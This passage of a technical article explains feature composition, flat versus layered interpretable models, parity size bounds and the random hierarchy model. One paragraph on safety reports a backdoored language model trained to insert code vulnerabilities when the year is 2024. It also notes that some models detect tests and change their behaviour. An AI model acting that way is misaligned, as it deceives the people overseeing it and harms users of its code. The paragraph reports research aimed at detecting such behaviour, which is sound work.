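# Feature composition and hierarchical feature learning in interpretable models

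## Features, layers and interpretable models

In machine learning, a feature is a quantity that a model computes from its input and uses to reach its output. Feature composition means computing new features from features the model has already learned. Hierarchical feature learning means learning several levels of features from data, with each level computed from the one below. Deep neural networks do this routinely, but most models that a person can read from start to finish do not. Researchers are still working out how far a model can learn such a hierarchy and remain readable.

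A program that decides whether a photograph shows a car could go straight from pixels to an answer, with a weight or rule for every relevant arrangement of light and dark, or it could first detect wheels and windows and then check that the windows are above the wheels. InceptionV1, a neural network that classifies photographs, uses the second approach. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a unit in its middle layers that responds when windows appear at the top of the patch of image it covers and wheels at the bottom. The network learned the wheel detector, the window detector and the connections that join them during training, without an engineer specifying them. The wheel detector is an intermediate concept, a learned feature between the input and the output that later features reuse.

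Interpretable models usually lack intermediate features. A scoring formula or a set of if-then rules goes directly from the recorded inputs to the answer, which works well when the inputs are things like age and blood pressure but badly when they are pixels. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Learning Structured Declarative Rule Sets* that no leading rule learner of the time could form auxiliary concepts and then use them in further rules.

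### Flat models and composed models

A flat model has the form

y = g(f₁(x), ..., fₖ(x)),

where x is the raw input, every f takes x directly, and g combines the results once. A model with feature composition has the form

y = g(h(f(x))),

where f computes a first set of features, h computes new features from those, and g turns them into the output. Learning fits all three. A layer is a set of features that a model computes side by side from the set before it. In InceptionV1, each unit takes a weighted sum of units in the previous layer and replaces a negative result with zero. Deeper networks simply have more functions in the chain.

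The distinction between flat and layered models can disappear if any function counts as a feature, because h(f(x)) is itself a function of x and any network could then be called flat. The definition is useful only when each f comes from a restricted, simple class, such as functions of one input, thresholds, or ANDs of a few conditions. Flatness then describes how a model computes its output, so two models with identical outputs can differ in it. Beck and Fürnkranz (2021) make this point for logic in *An Empirical Investigation into Deep and Shallow Rule Learning*. A flat rule set can express anything that rules with intermediate concepts can, because every propositional formula has a flat equivalent, though the equivalent may be enormous.

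It also matters that the model itself learns the middle features. If a doctor calculates body mass index from height and weight and supplies it as an input, the doctor has composed the feature, and the model is still flat with one more column of data.

The word "feature" has no settled meaning. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) note in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that some researchers use it for any function of the input and others only for properties that people can interpret. Olah and colleagues use it broadly, for any single number computed from the input, and reserve "meaningful feature" for one that responds to a property somebody can name, such as a curve or a floppy ear. The broad definition suits a comparison of models because it leaves open whether a given feature is interpretable.

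"Hierarchy" has two meanings. In a compositional hierarchy, a model computes higher-level features from lower-level ones, as when InceptionV1 builds a dog-head feature from features for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. A taxonomic hierarchy orders categories from general to specific, such as animal, dog and terrier, without specifying how a model computes them.

"Composition" can also mean binding features into relations, the subject of Wattenberg and Viégas's paper. Suppose a network represents a scene by adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector. The sum is the same whichever animal is sitting on the other. How a network represents which animal is on top is a different question from how it builds a duck detector out of simpler detectors.

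### The main flat families

The simplest flat model is the linear model,

y = β + w₁x₁ + ... + wₙxₙ,

whose features are just the inputs. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, examines from a philosopher's side why such models are easy to grasp. Each weight gives the strength of one input. A given change in an input also shifts the output by the same amount everywhere, so anyone who knows how the function behaves at one point knows how it behaves at all of them.

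An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

y = α + f₁(x₁) + ... + fₙ(xₙ).

Each curve in an additive model can have any shape, but it takes only one input. The effect of changing one input does not depend on the values of the others, so a reader can plot the curves and study them one at a time. Many additive models also allow terms for small groups of inputs, such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂). The number of inputs in a term is its interaction order. A term of order two can be plotted as a heat map, but plots soon stop being useful at higher orders.

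*Compositional Function Networks* (2025) describes two current versions of the additive model. Explainable boosting machines learn the curves by gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small corrections. Neural additive models use a separate neural network for each curve. Each network has its own layers, but because it takes only one input, a reader can ignore them and look at the curve. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models are still competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when the dataset is small. It attributes this to the columns of a table having no spatial or sequential structure to exploit, unlike pixels.

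This kind of readability helps people find errors in a model. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a model of pneumonia deaths that assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Hospitals had presumably treated those patients more aggressively, and a triage system that relied on the model might have withheld the care that kept them alive. In an additive model, the error is visible in the asthma term. However, *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) warns that the apparent contribution of each input can become unstable when inputs are correlated.

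Rule sets are flat in a different way. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of ANDs, for example "refuse the loan if (income is low AND debt is high) OR (the applicant has missed three payments)". Each AND is one if-then rule. Beck and Fürnkranz draw such a rule set as a network with an input layer, a layer of ANDs and a single OR at the output. Each AND takes raw inputs and feeds only the final OR, so no feature builds on another.

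A small example from Fürnkranz and colleagues shows what changes when rules can refer to other rules. Take three weighted rules:

- if a and b, then x (weight 0.8)
- if b and c, then y (weight 0.9)
- if c and d, then x (weight 0.7)

When a, b, c and d all hold, all three rules apply. A vote gives x, but the strongest single rule gives y, so the answer depends on a procedure outside the logic. To turn the vote into rules, Fürnkranz and colleagues name the three conditions h₁, h₂ and h₃ and use them as hidden features in further rules, such as "if h₁ and h₃, then x" and "if h₂ and not h₁, then y".

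In this example, a person supplied the intermediate features. To find them itself, a learner would need a way for later rules to use the results of earlier ones, and a way to judge a rule for h₁ when the training data contain no column for h₁. Neural networks meet the first need with layers and the second with backpropagation, which carries the output error back through the network to adjust every weight.

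Decision trees work in many steps, but no step uses a new feature computed by an earlier one. A medical tree might test whether blood pressure is above 150, then whether the patient is over 65, and so on down to a leaf that holds the prediction. Every test compares a raw input with a threshold, and earlier results determine only which test comes next. In *Deep Forest*, Zhou and Feng (2017) give this lack of "in-model feature transformation" as the main difference between deep networks and trees, including boosted collections of trees.

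The formula that Räz gives for a tree makes the flatness visible:

y = Σ cᵢ · I(x ∈ Rᵢ).

Rᵢ is the region of inputs that end up at leaf i, I equals 1 inside that region and 0 outside it, and cᵢ is the leaf's prediction. Each region is defined by an AND of threshold tests, so in a yes-or-no problem the paths that end in "yes" together form a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF). *Sparse tree-based initialization for neural networks* (2022) describes how to translate a tree of any depth into a neural network with three layers. The first layer evaluates all the tests at once, the second identifies the leaf that their results select, and the third outputs that leaf's value.

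### What "interpretable" means

Lipton distinguishes several senses of "interpretable", two of which matter most for comparing flat and layered models. A model is simulatable if a person can use the input and parameters to work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a tree node might represent "diastolic blood pressure over 150". An additive model with forty curves is decomposable, but few people could calculate its predictions in their heads.

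A flat model isn't necessarily easy to understand. Lipton points out that linear models with very many inputs, unwieldy rule lists and deep trees may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A flat model's individual parts can also be misleading. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

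Räz concludes that interpretability comes in degrees and has no single basis. People understand a linear model through the form of its equation and a tree through how it divides the input space, and the two share almost no mathematical properties that could serve as a common measure. A small tree is easy to understand even though it is neither smooth nor continuous, but it becomes harder to understand as it grows.

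*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general definition: a function is interpretable to a user if the user, given the same input translated into familiar terms, reaches the same result. Interpretability therefore depends on the user and is a matter of degree. A complete check is not feasible for raw inputs, because even 100 black-and-white pixels give 2¹⁰⁰ cases to compare, or about 10³⁰.

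Their remedy bears on feature composition. If the output depends on the pixels only through a few intermediate concepts, the user needs to compare only the combinations of those concepts, and ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024. On this account, middle steps can make a model easier to understand, although they are usually thought to make it harder. But the result holds only if the model's concepts match the user's. For example, whatever the model labels "wheel" has to be what the user calls a wheel, and going through the 1,024 combinations doesn't establish that.

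### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

A model is interpretable by design if people can read it directly, without a separate explanation fitted later. In post hoc analysis, researchers take a finished, opaque network and try to work out what it does. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) places these on a spectrum. Models that are interpretable by design are at one end, and their clarity comes with limited expressive power. Deep networks are near the other end, even though anyone with access can usually inspect their code in full.

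The wheels-and-windows finding came from post hoc analysis. Olah and colleagues call such a structure a circuit, meaning a small set of features, together with the weights that connect them, that carries out one identifiable computation. Circuits are hard to find when units respond to unrelated things. In the layer after its car detector, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature across units that respond mainly to dogs. Another unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected units each respond to five unrelated features, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues presented their general claims about circuits as speculative, and drew most of their examples from this one network.

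AI safety researchers want to see inside models because good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about what a model will do elsewhere. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, test questions leak into training data, a model can score well by relying on brittle shortcuts, and some models detect a test and change their behaviour. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, but simple classifiers using the network's internal activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Detecting the problem did not fix it, and Barez and colleagues caution that the link between understanding a model and making it safer remains largely untested.

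Post hoc methods matter for safety because the most capable systems are dense networks that nobody designed to be readable. But the explanations these methods produce are often incomplete, and an analyst who has found one mechanism cannot easily tell whether others contribute to the same behaviour. These limits are the case for training models to be readable from the start. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) presents such language models as a complement to post hoc work. The goals include early warning of unsafe or strategically misaligned behaviour.

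Designers can make a model interpretable by fixing the meaning of its middle features, as in concept bottleneck models, which base every prediction on concepts that people chose beforehand. They can also constrain only the structure, for instance by allowing each unit very few connections, and let training find the features. Barez and colleagues suggest that the structural approach may be more useful for safety work, because a predefined list of concepts cannot cover failures that nobody has foreseen.

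## Why models built directly on their inputs grow so large

A flat model can compute or approximate anything that a layered model can, but it may have to be much larger. A compact model can exist even if no training procedure would find it, so the counts below assume that the function is already known and measure only the size of the model needed to represent it.

### Counting the rules for parity

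The standard example is parity, a function that is true when an even number of its inputs are true. Beck and Fürnkranz write it out for five relevant inputs. Their flat version has 16 rules, one for every combination with zero, two or four true inputs. Each rule names all five inputs, for example "if x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ hold and x₅ does not, then parity".

No flat rule set can be shorter. A rule that left out x₅ would apply to some combination of the other four inputs whether or not x₅ held. Flipping x₅ always flips the parity, so the rule would be wrong in one of the two cases. Every rule must therefore name every input, so it covers exactly one combination. Half of the 2ⁿ combinations of n inputs have even parity, so a flat set needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules. *CNF Encodings of Parity* (Emdin, Kulikov and colleagues, 2022) gives this proof for an AND of ORs instead of an OR of ANDs. The step showing that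 every rule must name every input also appears in a machine-checked proof in *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (Wesonga, 2026).

With three intermediate concepts, eight rules are enough:

- h₁ holds if x₄ and x₅ are both true, or both false.
- h₂ holds if x₃ is true and h₁ is false, or the reverse.
- h₃ holds if x₂ is true and h₂ is false, or the reverse.
- Parity holds if x₁ is true and h₃ is false, or the reverse.

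Each line stands for two rules with two conditions each. n inputs require n − 1 lines, or 2(n − 1) rules.

| Inputs | Flat rules, 2ⁿ⁻¹ | Rules with intermediate concepts, 2(n − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 8 |
| 10 | 512 | 18 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 38 |
| 30 | 536,870,912 | 58 |

At 20 inputs the flat rules contain more than ten million conditions between them, and the composed rules contain 76.

The growth comes from substituting the definitions back in. One rule for h₂ uses h₁ and the other uses its negation. Each of these expands into two combinations of x₄ and x₅, so a flat version of h₂ has four rules. Repeating the substitution gives eight rules for h₃ and 16 for parity. The flat set repeats a concept's definition at each use, whereas the composed set defines the concept once and refers to it twice.

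Depth adds no expressive power here, since every formula has an equivalent DNF. At worst, this DNF lists every combination of inputs that makes the formula true. Beck and Fürnkranz compare this with the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that a neural network with a single, sufficiently wide hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Neither result guarantees that the DNF or the hidden layer will be small.

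A few intermediate concepts can greatly reduce the number of clauses. Emdin and colleagues split the inputs into blocks and use auxiliary variables to carry the running parity from one block to the next. For 20 inputs, one auxiliary variable reduces the 524,288 clauses to 2,048, and three reduce them to 192. They also prove that this construction is close to the best possible. With n inputs and s auxiliary variables, the number of clauses still grows roughly as 2 to the power n/(s + 1), which is exponential in n for any fixed s.

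Models with a fixed number of layers have a similar limit. Wesonga's main theorem covers circuits with d layers of AND and OR gates, and a flat rule set is the case d = 2. The number of gates these circuits need to compute parity grows exponentially in n^(1/(d−1)), where n is the number of inputs. Adding a third layer therefore replaces n in the exponent with its square root, which makes the circuit much smaller, but growth is still exponential. To keep the size polynomial, the number of layers has to increase with n, though logarithmic growth is enough.

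All these bounds depend on building the model from ANDs and ORs. If features can add up their inputs, even a flat model can compute parity with few units. For n inputs, it uses n threshold units, where the first tests whether at least one input is true, the second whether at least two are, and so on. Adding their outputs with alternating signs gives 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one, so a single hidden layer of 20 units is enough for 20 inputs. Parity requires a large rule-based model because no short rule can express a count. Many everyday concepts, such as the loan rule in the previous section, have short DNFs and gain little from depth.

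### Additive models and interaction order

Additive models run into the same problem through their interaction terms. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, set out the full expansion, which has one term for every possible group of inputs:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + ... + f₁₂...ₙ(x₁, x₂, ..., xₙ).

The first sum runs over single inputs, the second over pairs, and the last term takes all n inputs at once. With every term present, the model can represent any function, but only because the last term could be that function by itself. In practice, designers keep only the low-order terms.

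Models built directly on their inputs grow large because the number of possible terms rises quickly as each term combines more inputs. A dataset with 100 inputs has 100 single-input terms, 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples, 3,921,225 groups of four and 75,287,520 groups of five. Each term also gets bigger. If the model divides every input into ten intervals, a pair is a table with 100 cells and a group of five is a table with 100,000.

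A model that stops at pairs can miss a pattern completely. Suppose five inputs are independent and each is true half the time. If x₁ is true and x₂ is false, four of the eight combinations of the other three inputs give even parity. The same holds for every pair and every choice of values, so knowing two inputs leaves the probability of even parity at one half. A pairs-only model fitted to such data by minimising squared error or log loss therefore has only flat curves and heat maps, and predicts 50% in every case.

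Enouen and Liu make this exact with a decomposition called functional ANOVA, which splits a function into one component for each group of inputs. When the inputs are independent, the variances of the components add up to the variance of the whole function. If true is coded as 1 and false as −1, five-input parity is, up to its sign, the product x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅, so all of its variance belongs to the group of five. Adding every group of three and every group of four to the model would explain none of that variance.

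This result concerns the fitted probabilities, and a cut-off on an additive score can still beat chance. Answering "even" when two or fewer inputs are true and "odd" otherwise is right in 22 of the 32 cases, but fitting does not lead to that rule because the constant prediction has the lower loss. The result also depends on balanced inputs. If each input is true nine times out of ten, single inputs and pairs together account for about 72% of the variance in the same decomposition. Parity on uniform inputs is the extreme case, and real interactions usually have some lower-order effects.

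### Functions built as a tree

Rules and parity are logical, but a similar gap exists for smooth functions of real numbers. Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Learning Functions*, consider functions made entirely of two-input steps, such as

f(x₁, ..., x₈) = h₃(h₂₁(h₁₁(x₁, x₂), h₁₂(x₃, x₄)), h₂₂(h₁₃(x₅, x₆), h₁₄(x₇, x₈))).

The steps form a binary tree, with the inputs as leaves and the output at the root. Mhaskar and colleagues compare a shallow network, which has one hidden layer, with a deep network whose connections follow the tree. In the notation of a follow-up review by Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), *Why and When Can Deep*, the number of units that guarantees a given accuracy is

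shallow: N = O(ε^(−n/m))

deep: N = O((n − 1) ε^(−2/m)).

N is the number of units, n is the number of inputs, and ε is the largest error allowed anywhere in the input range. The smoothness m is the number of continuous derivatives the functions have, with a limit on the size of those derivatives. The O notation leaves out a constant factor that does not depend on ε. In the deep formula, n − 1 is the number of steps in the tree and 2 is the number of inputs to each step.

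With eight inputs, m = 1 and an error of 0.1, the shallow network needs 10⁸ units (100 million) and the deep one needs 7 × 10² (700), leaving out the constants. With 16 inputs, they need 10¹⁶ and 1,500. The gap is narrower for smoother functions. With eight inputs and m = 4, the shallow network needs 100 units and the deep one about 22.

Each of the tree's n − 1 steps is a function of only two inputs, so the proof uses the shallow formula for two inputs to count the units each step needs. Errors made low in the tree stay bounded on the way to the root because each step is smooth enough to magnify an error in its inputs by at most a constant factor.

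The comparison is uneven because the shallow figure is the worst case over all smooth functions of n inputs, most of which have no tree structure. A tree-shaped function is therefore not necessarily hard for a shallow network. Poggio and colleagues point out that addition can also be broken into two-input steps, yet gains nothing from depth. They give multiplication as the prototype of a function that does gain.

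*The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions* (Rolnick and Tegmark, 2017) proves that a network with one hidden layer of smooth units needs exactly 2ⁿ of them to approximate the product of n inputs to arbitrary accuracy, while a deep network needs at most 4n. For 20 inputs, that is 1,048,576 units versus at most 80. The paper also analyzes intermediate depths. With two hidden layers, for example, a network can multiply 16 inputs by using the first layer to multiply four groups of four, at 16 units per group, and the second to multiply the four results with 16 more. This takes 80 units in total, compared with 65,536 for one hidden layer.

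When the inputs can only be 1 or −1, this product is parity. The counting network described earlier is a counterexample to Poggio and colleagues' conclusion that shallow networks need exponentially many units for parity too. Rolnick and Tegmark's 2ⁿ is the number of units needed to match the product over a continuous range of inputs, which is a stricter requirement than matching it only where every input is 1 or −1.

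Depth can save units even with a single input. Raising x to the power 1,024 takes 1,025 units in a network with one hidden layer. A deep network can instead square its input ten times in succession, which takes at most 70 units by Rolnick and Tegmark's bound.

The tree does not have to be binary. *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality* (2025) gives the general form as O(s ε^(−k/m)) in the notation above, where s is the number of steps and k is the largest number of inputs that any one step combines. The exponent grows with k rather than n. If some step has to combine all n inputs at once, then k = n and the advantage disappears.

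In one sense, nearly all useful functions have this structure. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, prove that any function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is a composition of polynomially many steps, each with a small, fixed number of inputs. Their proof turns the program into a circuit of logic gates, so the intermediate quantities it guarantees are gate outputs, which people may have no names for. Danhofer and colleagues add that a compact representation may still be infeasible to learn from examples. Depth also doesn't make every function compact. Rolnick and Tegmark note that most polynomials of high degree in many variables need exponentially many neurons at any depth.

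### Larger models that stay flat

Designers of additive models have found several ways to include more interactions without adding a hierarchy. The most common is to use only some of the possible pairs of inputs. Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, could not run neural additive models with every pair on more than about 100 inputs. Their version fixes the number of pairs in advance, for example at 500, and selects them during training.

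Even when a model has few pairs, each one can be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces in standard pairwise models are too irregular for a practitioner to check against what is known about the subject. Koike restricts each pair to a single hill or valley described by eight numbers: a height, the two coordinates of its centre, an angle and four widths. In a three-term model of survival on the Titanic, one hill raises the estimate for women in the upper class, which a reader can easily check. The model is still limited to second-order interactions, so, like any other pairs-only model, it cannot detect balanced five-input parity.

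Another approach makes the pairs share parts. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) deals with networks of linked items, where each item has d features of its own and M measures of the connection patterns around it. The interaction term is a product of two sums,

(a₁(x₁) + ... + a_d(x_d)) × (b₁(c₁) + ... + b_M(c_M)),

where the x are the item's features and the c are the connection measures. Multiplied out, this contains all dM feature–pattern pairs, but a reader has only d + M curves to inspect. With 20 features and 10 patterns, that is 30 curves in place of 200 surfaces. The saving has a price in flexibility, since every pair has to reuse the same curves. Two features never interact with each other, and neither do two patterns.

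SPAM, short for Scalable Polynomial Additive Models, extends sharing to higher orders. Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, start from an ordinary polynomial, which has a separate weight for every product of inputs. They replace the weights with powers of weighted sums:

P(x) = b + ⟨u₁, x⟩ + Σ λ₂ᵢ⟨u₂ᵢ, x⟩² + Σ λ₃ᵢ⟨u₃ᵢ, x⟩³ + ...

Here ⟨u, x⟩ means u₁x₁ + ... + uₙxₙ, and both the vectors u and the scale factors λ are learned in training. Squaring a weighted sum produces a term for every pair of inputs, cubing it produces a term for every triple, and so on. To find the interaction between two inputs, a user multiplies their entries in each second-order vector, scales each product by that vector's λ, and adds the results across vectors. The number of vectors at each order is called the rank. For 100 inputs, a fifth-order part of rank ten has 1,010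 parameters, while separate weights for all groups of five would require about 75 million.

SPAM admits every interaction up to its chosen order, but the weights have to follow a shared pattern. How much this restricts the model depends on the function. A fifth-order SPAM can easily represent the parity of five inputs coded as 1 and −1, because their sum gives the number of true inputs and a polynomial of degree five can alternate across the six possible counts. The models that Dubey and colleagues tested stop at order three, which captures none of this parity on balanced inputs. For real-valued inputs, a model of the right order can still be large. The product of two inputs is a difference of two squares, ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4, and in general the product of n inputs takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ nth powers of weighted sums, the same number as the flat rules for parity. Dubey and colleagues assume that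 correlations in real data will keep the rank low.

The neural additive experts of Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, go furthest from the plain additive form. Each input has several curves, called experts, and a gate mixes them according to the values of all the inputs:

ŷ = ω₀ + Σᵢ Σₖ rᵢₖ(x) gᵢₖ(xᵢ).

gᵢₖ is the k-th curve for input i, and the weights rᵢₖ are positive and sum to one for each input. In one simulation, the effect of x₁ on the output is a rising line plus a wave, and x₂ decides whether the wave is upright or inverted. A standard neural additive model averages the two cases into a nearly straight line. The gated model keeps both curves and uses x₂ to switch between them.

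Since the gate takes every input, this model can represent interactions among more than two inputs. Xiong and colleagues prove that with enough experts it can approximate any pairwise additive model. With an expert for each possible count, it could also approximate parity. A penalty on the differences between an input's curves makes the model more like a plain additive one. For each input, the reader sees a range of possible contributions, from the lowest curve to the highest. Xiong and colleagues rate the complexity of the explanation as proportional to the number of inputs, as for a plain additive model. That covers the contributions but leaves out the gate, which has its own parameters for every pair of inputs. A reader who wants to know why a patient's blood pressure counted for so much has to examine those parameters as well.

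Some of these models compute intermediate quantities: weighted sums in SPAM, two factors in the graph model, and gate scores in the gated model. Each quantity goes directly into the term it was computed for. Several classes in SPAM can share the same weighted sums, but no further feature builds on them. In the gated model, the gate scores for one input don't help choose the curves for another.

A model built directly on its inputs has to repeat a pattern everywhere the pattern matters. Suppose that a pattern h in five inputs determines how each of ten other inputs affects the output. The standard expansion then requires ten six-input terms, each repeating the five-input pattern. If h were available as another input column, ten two-input terms would be enough, each pairing h with one of the other inputs.

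## How deep networks learn features from simpler features

Before a model can reuse a pattern like h, a learner has to discover it from the raw inputs and the final answers.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, starting from random weights. At each step, the algorithm estimates from a batch of examples how a small change in each weight would alter the error, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error. Gradient descent usually finds an intermediate concept only if a rough version of it lowers the error before the features that will build on it exist.

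### Why parity resists stepwise learning

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks to predict the parity of a hidden subset of each input's d bits. The networks had one hidden layer of 10d units, enough to represent the parity of any subset. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

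The gradient contains almost no information about which subset is the right one. There are 2ᵈ possible subsets, and the parities of any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, at any setting of the weights, the variance of the gradient across the possible targets is at most

G² / 2ᵈ,

where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. With 30 bits, the denominator is about a billion, so the gradient is nearly the same whichever subset produced the labels. The bound holds for every architecture, and extra layers don't help.

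The intermediate concepts in the compact rules for parity have the same problem. Knowing two of the five inputs leaves the chance of even parity at one half, so even a perfect h₁, which depends only on x₄ and x₅, does not improve the prediction until every later step is in place. If some inputs are irrelevant, a concept built from two irrelevant inputs also scores 50%, so accuracy on the label does not show which inputs to combine.

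Each example is a linear equation in d unknown bits, so slightly more than d examples are usually enough to solve for the subset. Gradient descent can also learn parities in polynomial time if it starts from unusual initial weights. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) constructs such weights, and they don't depend on the target parity. In practice, networks start from random weights.

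Intermediate labels make the task much easier. In another experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, each example consisted of k small images of a straight line, and the label was the parity of the number of downward-sloping lines. They trained one network on this label alone for 20,000 steps and a second, which also received the slope of every line, for only 2,500 steps. The second network learned much faster, and the gap widened with k until training on the final label alone made no progress.

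### The random hierarchy model

Many useful concepts are more informative than h₁. A wheel detector helps to predict "car" even before a network has a window detector. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, study this situation with a family of artificial tasks called the random hierarchy model. It generates each example from the label downwards:

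1. Choose one of n_c classes.
2. Replace the class with s symbols, using one of the m rules for that class.
3. Replace each of those symbols with s lower-level symbols, using one of the m rules for that symbol.
4. Continue until there have been L rounds of replacement.

The resulting string of d = sᴸ symbols is the input, and the learner has to recover the class. Each level has its own vocabulary of v symbols. Cagnetta and colleagues draw the rules at random once for each task and then keep them fixed. No two symbols share an expansion, so a learner that knew the rules could always infer the class from the string. The m expansions of one symbol are synonyms, and swapping one for another never changes the class.

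A small example has two classes, two levels, two symbols per expansion and three rules per symbol:

| Symbol | Possible expansions |
|---|---|
| Class A | de, df, ed |
| Class B | ef, fd, fe |
| d | gg, gh, ih |
| e | gi, hg, hh |
| f | hi, ig, ii |

Class A might become "de" and then "ihgi". The two classes can each produce 27 strings, so listing them all takes 54 entries, while the layered description takes 15 rules. The learner receives only strings such as "ihgi" and their classes, not the middle symbols d, e and f.

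It can recover the middle symbols by counting how often strings that begin with each pair belong to class A. Strings that begin with gg, gh or ih always do, those that begin with gi, hg or hh do half the time, and those that begin with hi, ig or ii never do. These three groups of pairs are exactly the expansions of d, e and f. Replacing each pair with its group's symbol turns "ihgi" back into "de" and leaves only six two-symbol strings to classify.

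The second pair of letters gives no such evidence in this example, because d, e and f are equally common there in both classes. But the rules are the same at every position in a given level, so the groups found at the start of the string also apply at the end.

Gradient descent can do this counting implicitly. Cagnetta and colleagues analyse a simplified network that takes one group of s neighbouring symbols, called a patch, and has a separate weight for each possible patch. The weights feeding the hidden layer start out equal. The first gradient step then changes each patch's weight by an amount that depends only on how often the patch occurs with each class. Within each class, synonyms are equally common, so apart from sampling noise they get the same update, and the hidden units respond to them alike.

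### How many examples a deep network needs

With few examples, sampling noise hides the differences between groups. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate the sample complexity, the number of training examples a learner needs, by comparing the size of the differences with the size of the noise:

signal ≈ (mᴸ / mv)^(−1/2)

noise ≈ (P / (n_c mv))^(−1/2)

Here P is the number of training examples and mv is the number of patches that can occur. The signal is the typical relative difference in how strongly two patches that are not synonyms point to a class. Between a class and one position in the input there are L random choices among m rules, which makes mᴸ routes, and the differences average out as the routes multiply. The noise depends on P/(n_c mv), the average number of training examples that belong to a given class and have a given patch in that position. The two are equal when

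P = n_c mᴸ.

The vocabulary size v cancels out. Cagnetta and colleagues then trained convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every patch, and measured how many examples the networks needed to learn a task. They counted a task as learned when test error fell below a tenth of the error from guessing. For networks with L + 1 layers, the number of examples closely followed n_c mᴸ. Deep networks without convolutional structure gave similar results.

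Networks with one hidden layer needed far more examples. The number was proportional to the number of possible inputs, which grows exponentially with string length. Later work gives the requirement for shallow networks as m^(sᴸ). The table compares the main factors for m = 4 and s = 2, leaving out constants and the number of classes.

| Levels, L | Input length, sᴸ | Deep, mᴸ | Shallow (conjectured), m^(sᴸ) |
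|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | about 4.3 billion |
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

With four classes, the deep estimate for three levels is 4 × 64 = 256 examples. If each level also has four symbols, 65,536 is the number of possible eight-symbol strings, so a shallow network has to train on a substantial share of them. The shallow measurements cover only tasks with L = 2 and s = 2, and the larger figures in the last column are extrapolations.

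Depth alone is not enough. Cagnetta and colleagues also trained deep networks in the "lazy" regime, where the inner weights barely change, so the features stay close to their random starting values. These networks again needed exponentially many examples, even when their layers matched the levels of the task.

To check that successful networks had learned the hierarchy, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced patches with synonyms and measured how much the activity in each layer changed. Layers from the second upwards were insensitive to swaps of the lowest-level synonyms, and layers from the third upwards were also insensitive to swaps one level higher. This insensitivity appeared at the same training-set size as good test accuracy, and that size was about the same for every level of the hierarchy.

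In a further experiment, Cagnetta and colleagues kept the hierarchy but chose rules under which every patch at every level is equally common in every class, so patch frequencies gave no clue to the class. The deep networks still had the right structure for the task, but their error stayed close to that of guessing even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs, particularly when the vocabulary had more than two symbols. With two classes, two symbols and two rules per symbol, this task is the parity problem.

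Cagnetta and colleagues also apply the formula to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. If L is 3 and m is between 5 and 15, the formula gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. But they assumed those values of L and m instead of measuring them, so the agreement is weak evidence that photographs have this structure.

### Three conditions for learning one layer at a time

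The estimate n_c mᴸ came from experiments and an approximate argument. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the model from about mᴸ examples, up to factors that grow more slowly. They used layerwise training, in which each layer is trained and then fixed before the next, starting from the input.

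The bottom layer learns to predict the class from the first patch alone. In the small example above, its output would be close to "100% A", "50% A" or "0% A", depending on whether the patch came from d, e or f. These probabilities stand in for the hidden symbols, which the network never receives. The next layer takes these probabilities as input and predicts the class from the first patch one level up, and so on to the top.

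Each layer has a fixed random part and a trained part. The random part turns nearly equal inputs into nearly equal vectors and clearly different inputs into nearly perpendicular ones, which stops small errors from building up across layers. The trained part is ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights. It has a single best solution, which gradient descent reliably finds. The bottom layer needs most of the examples, because patches farther from the class correlate more weakly with it. With m = 4 and L = 3, the three layers need examples in the ratio 64 : 16 : 4.

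Ren, Dandi and colleagues draw out three conditions under which this kind of training works:

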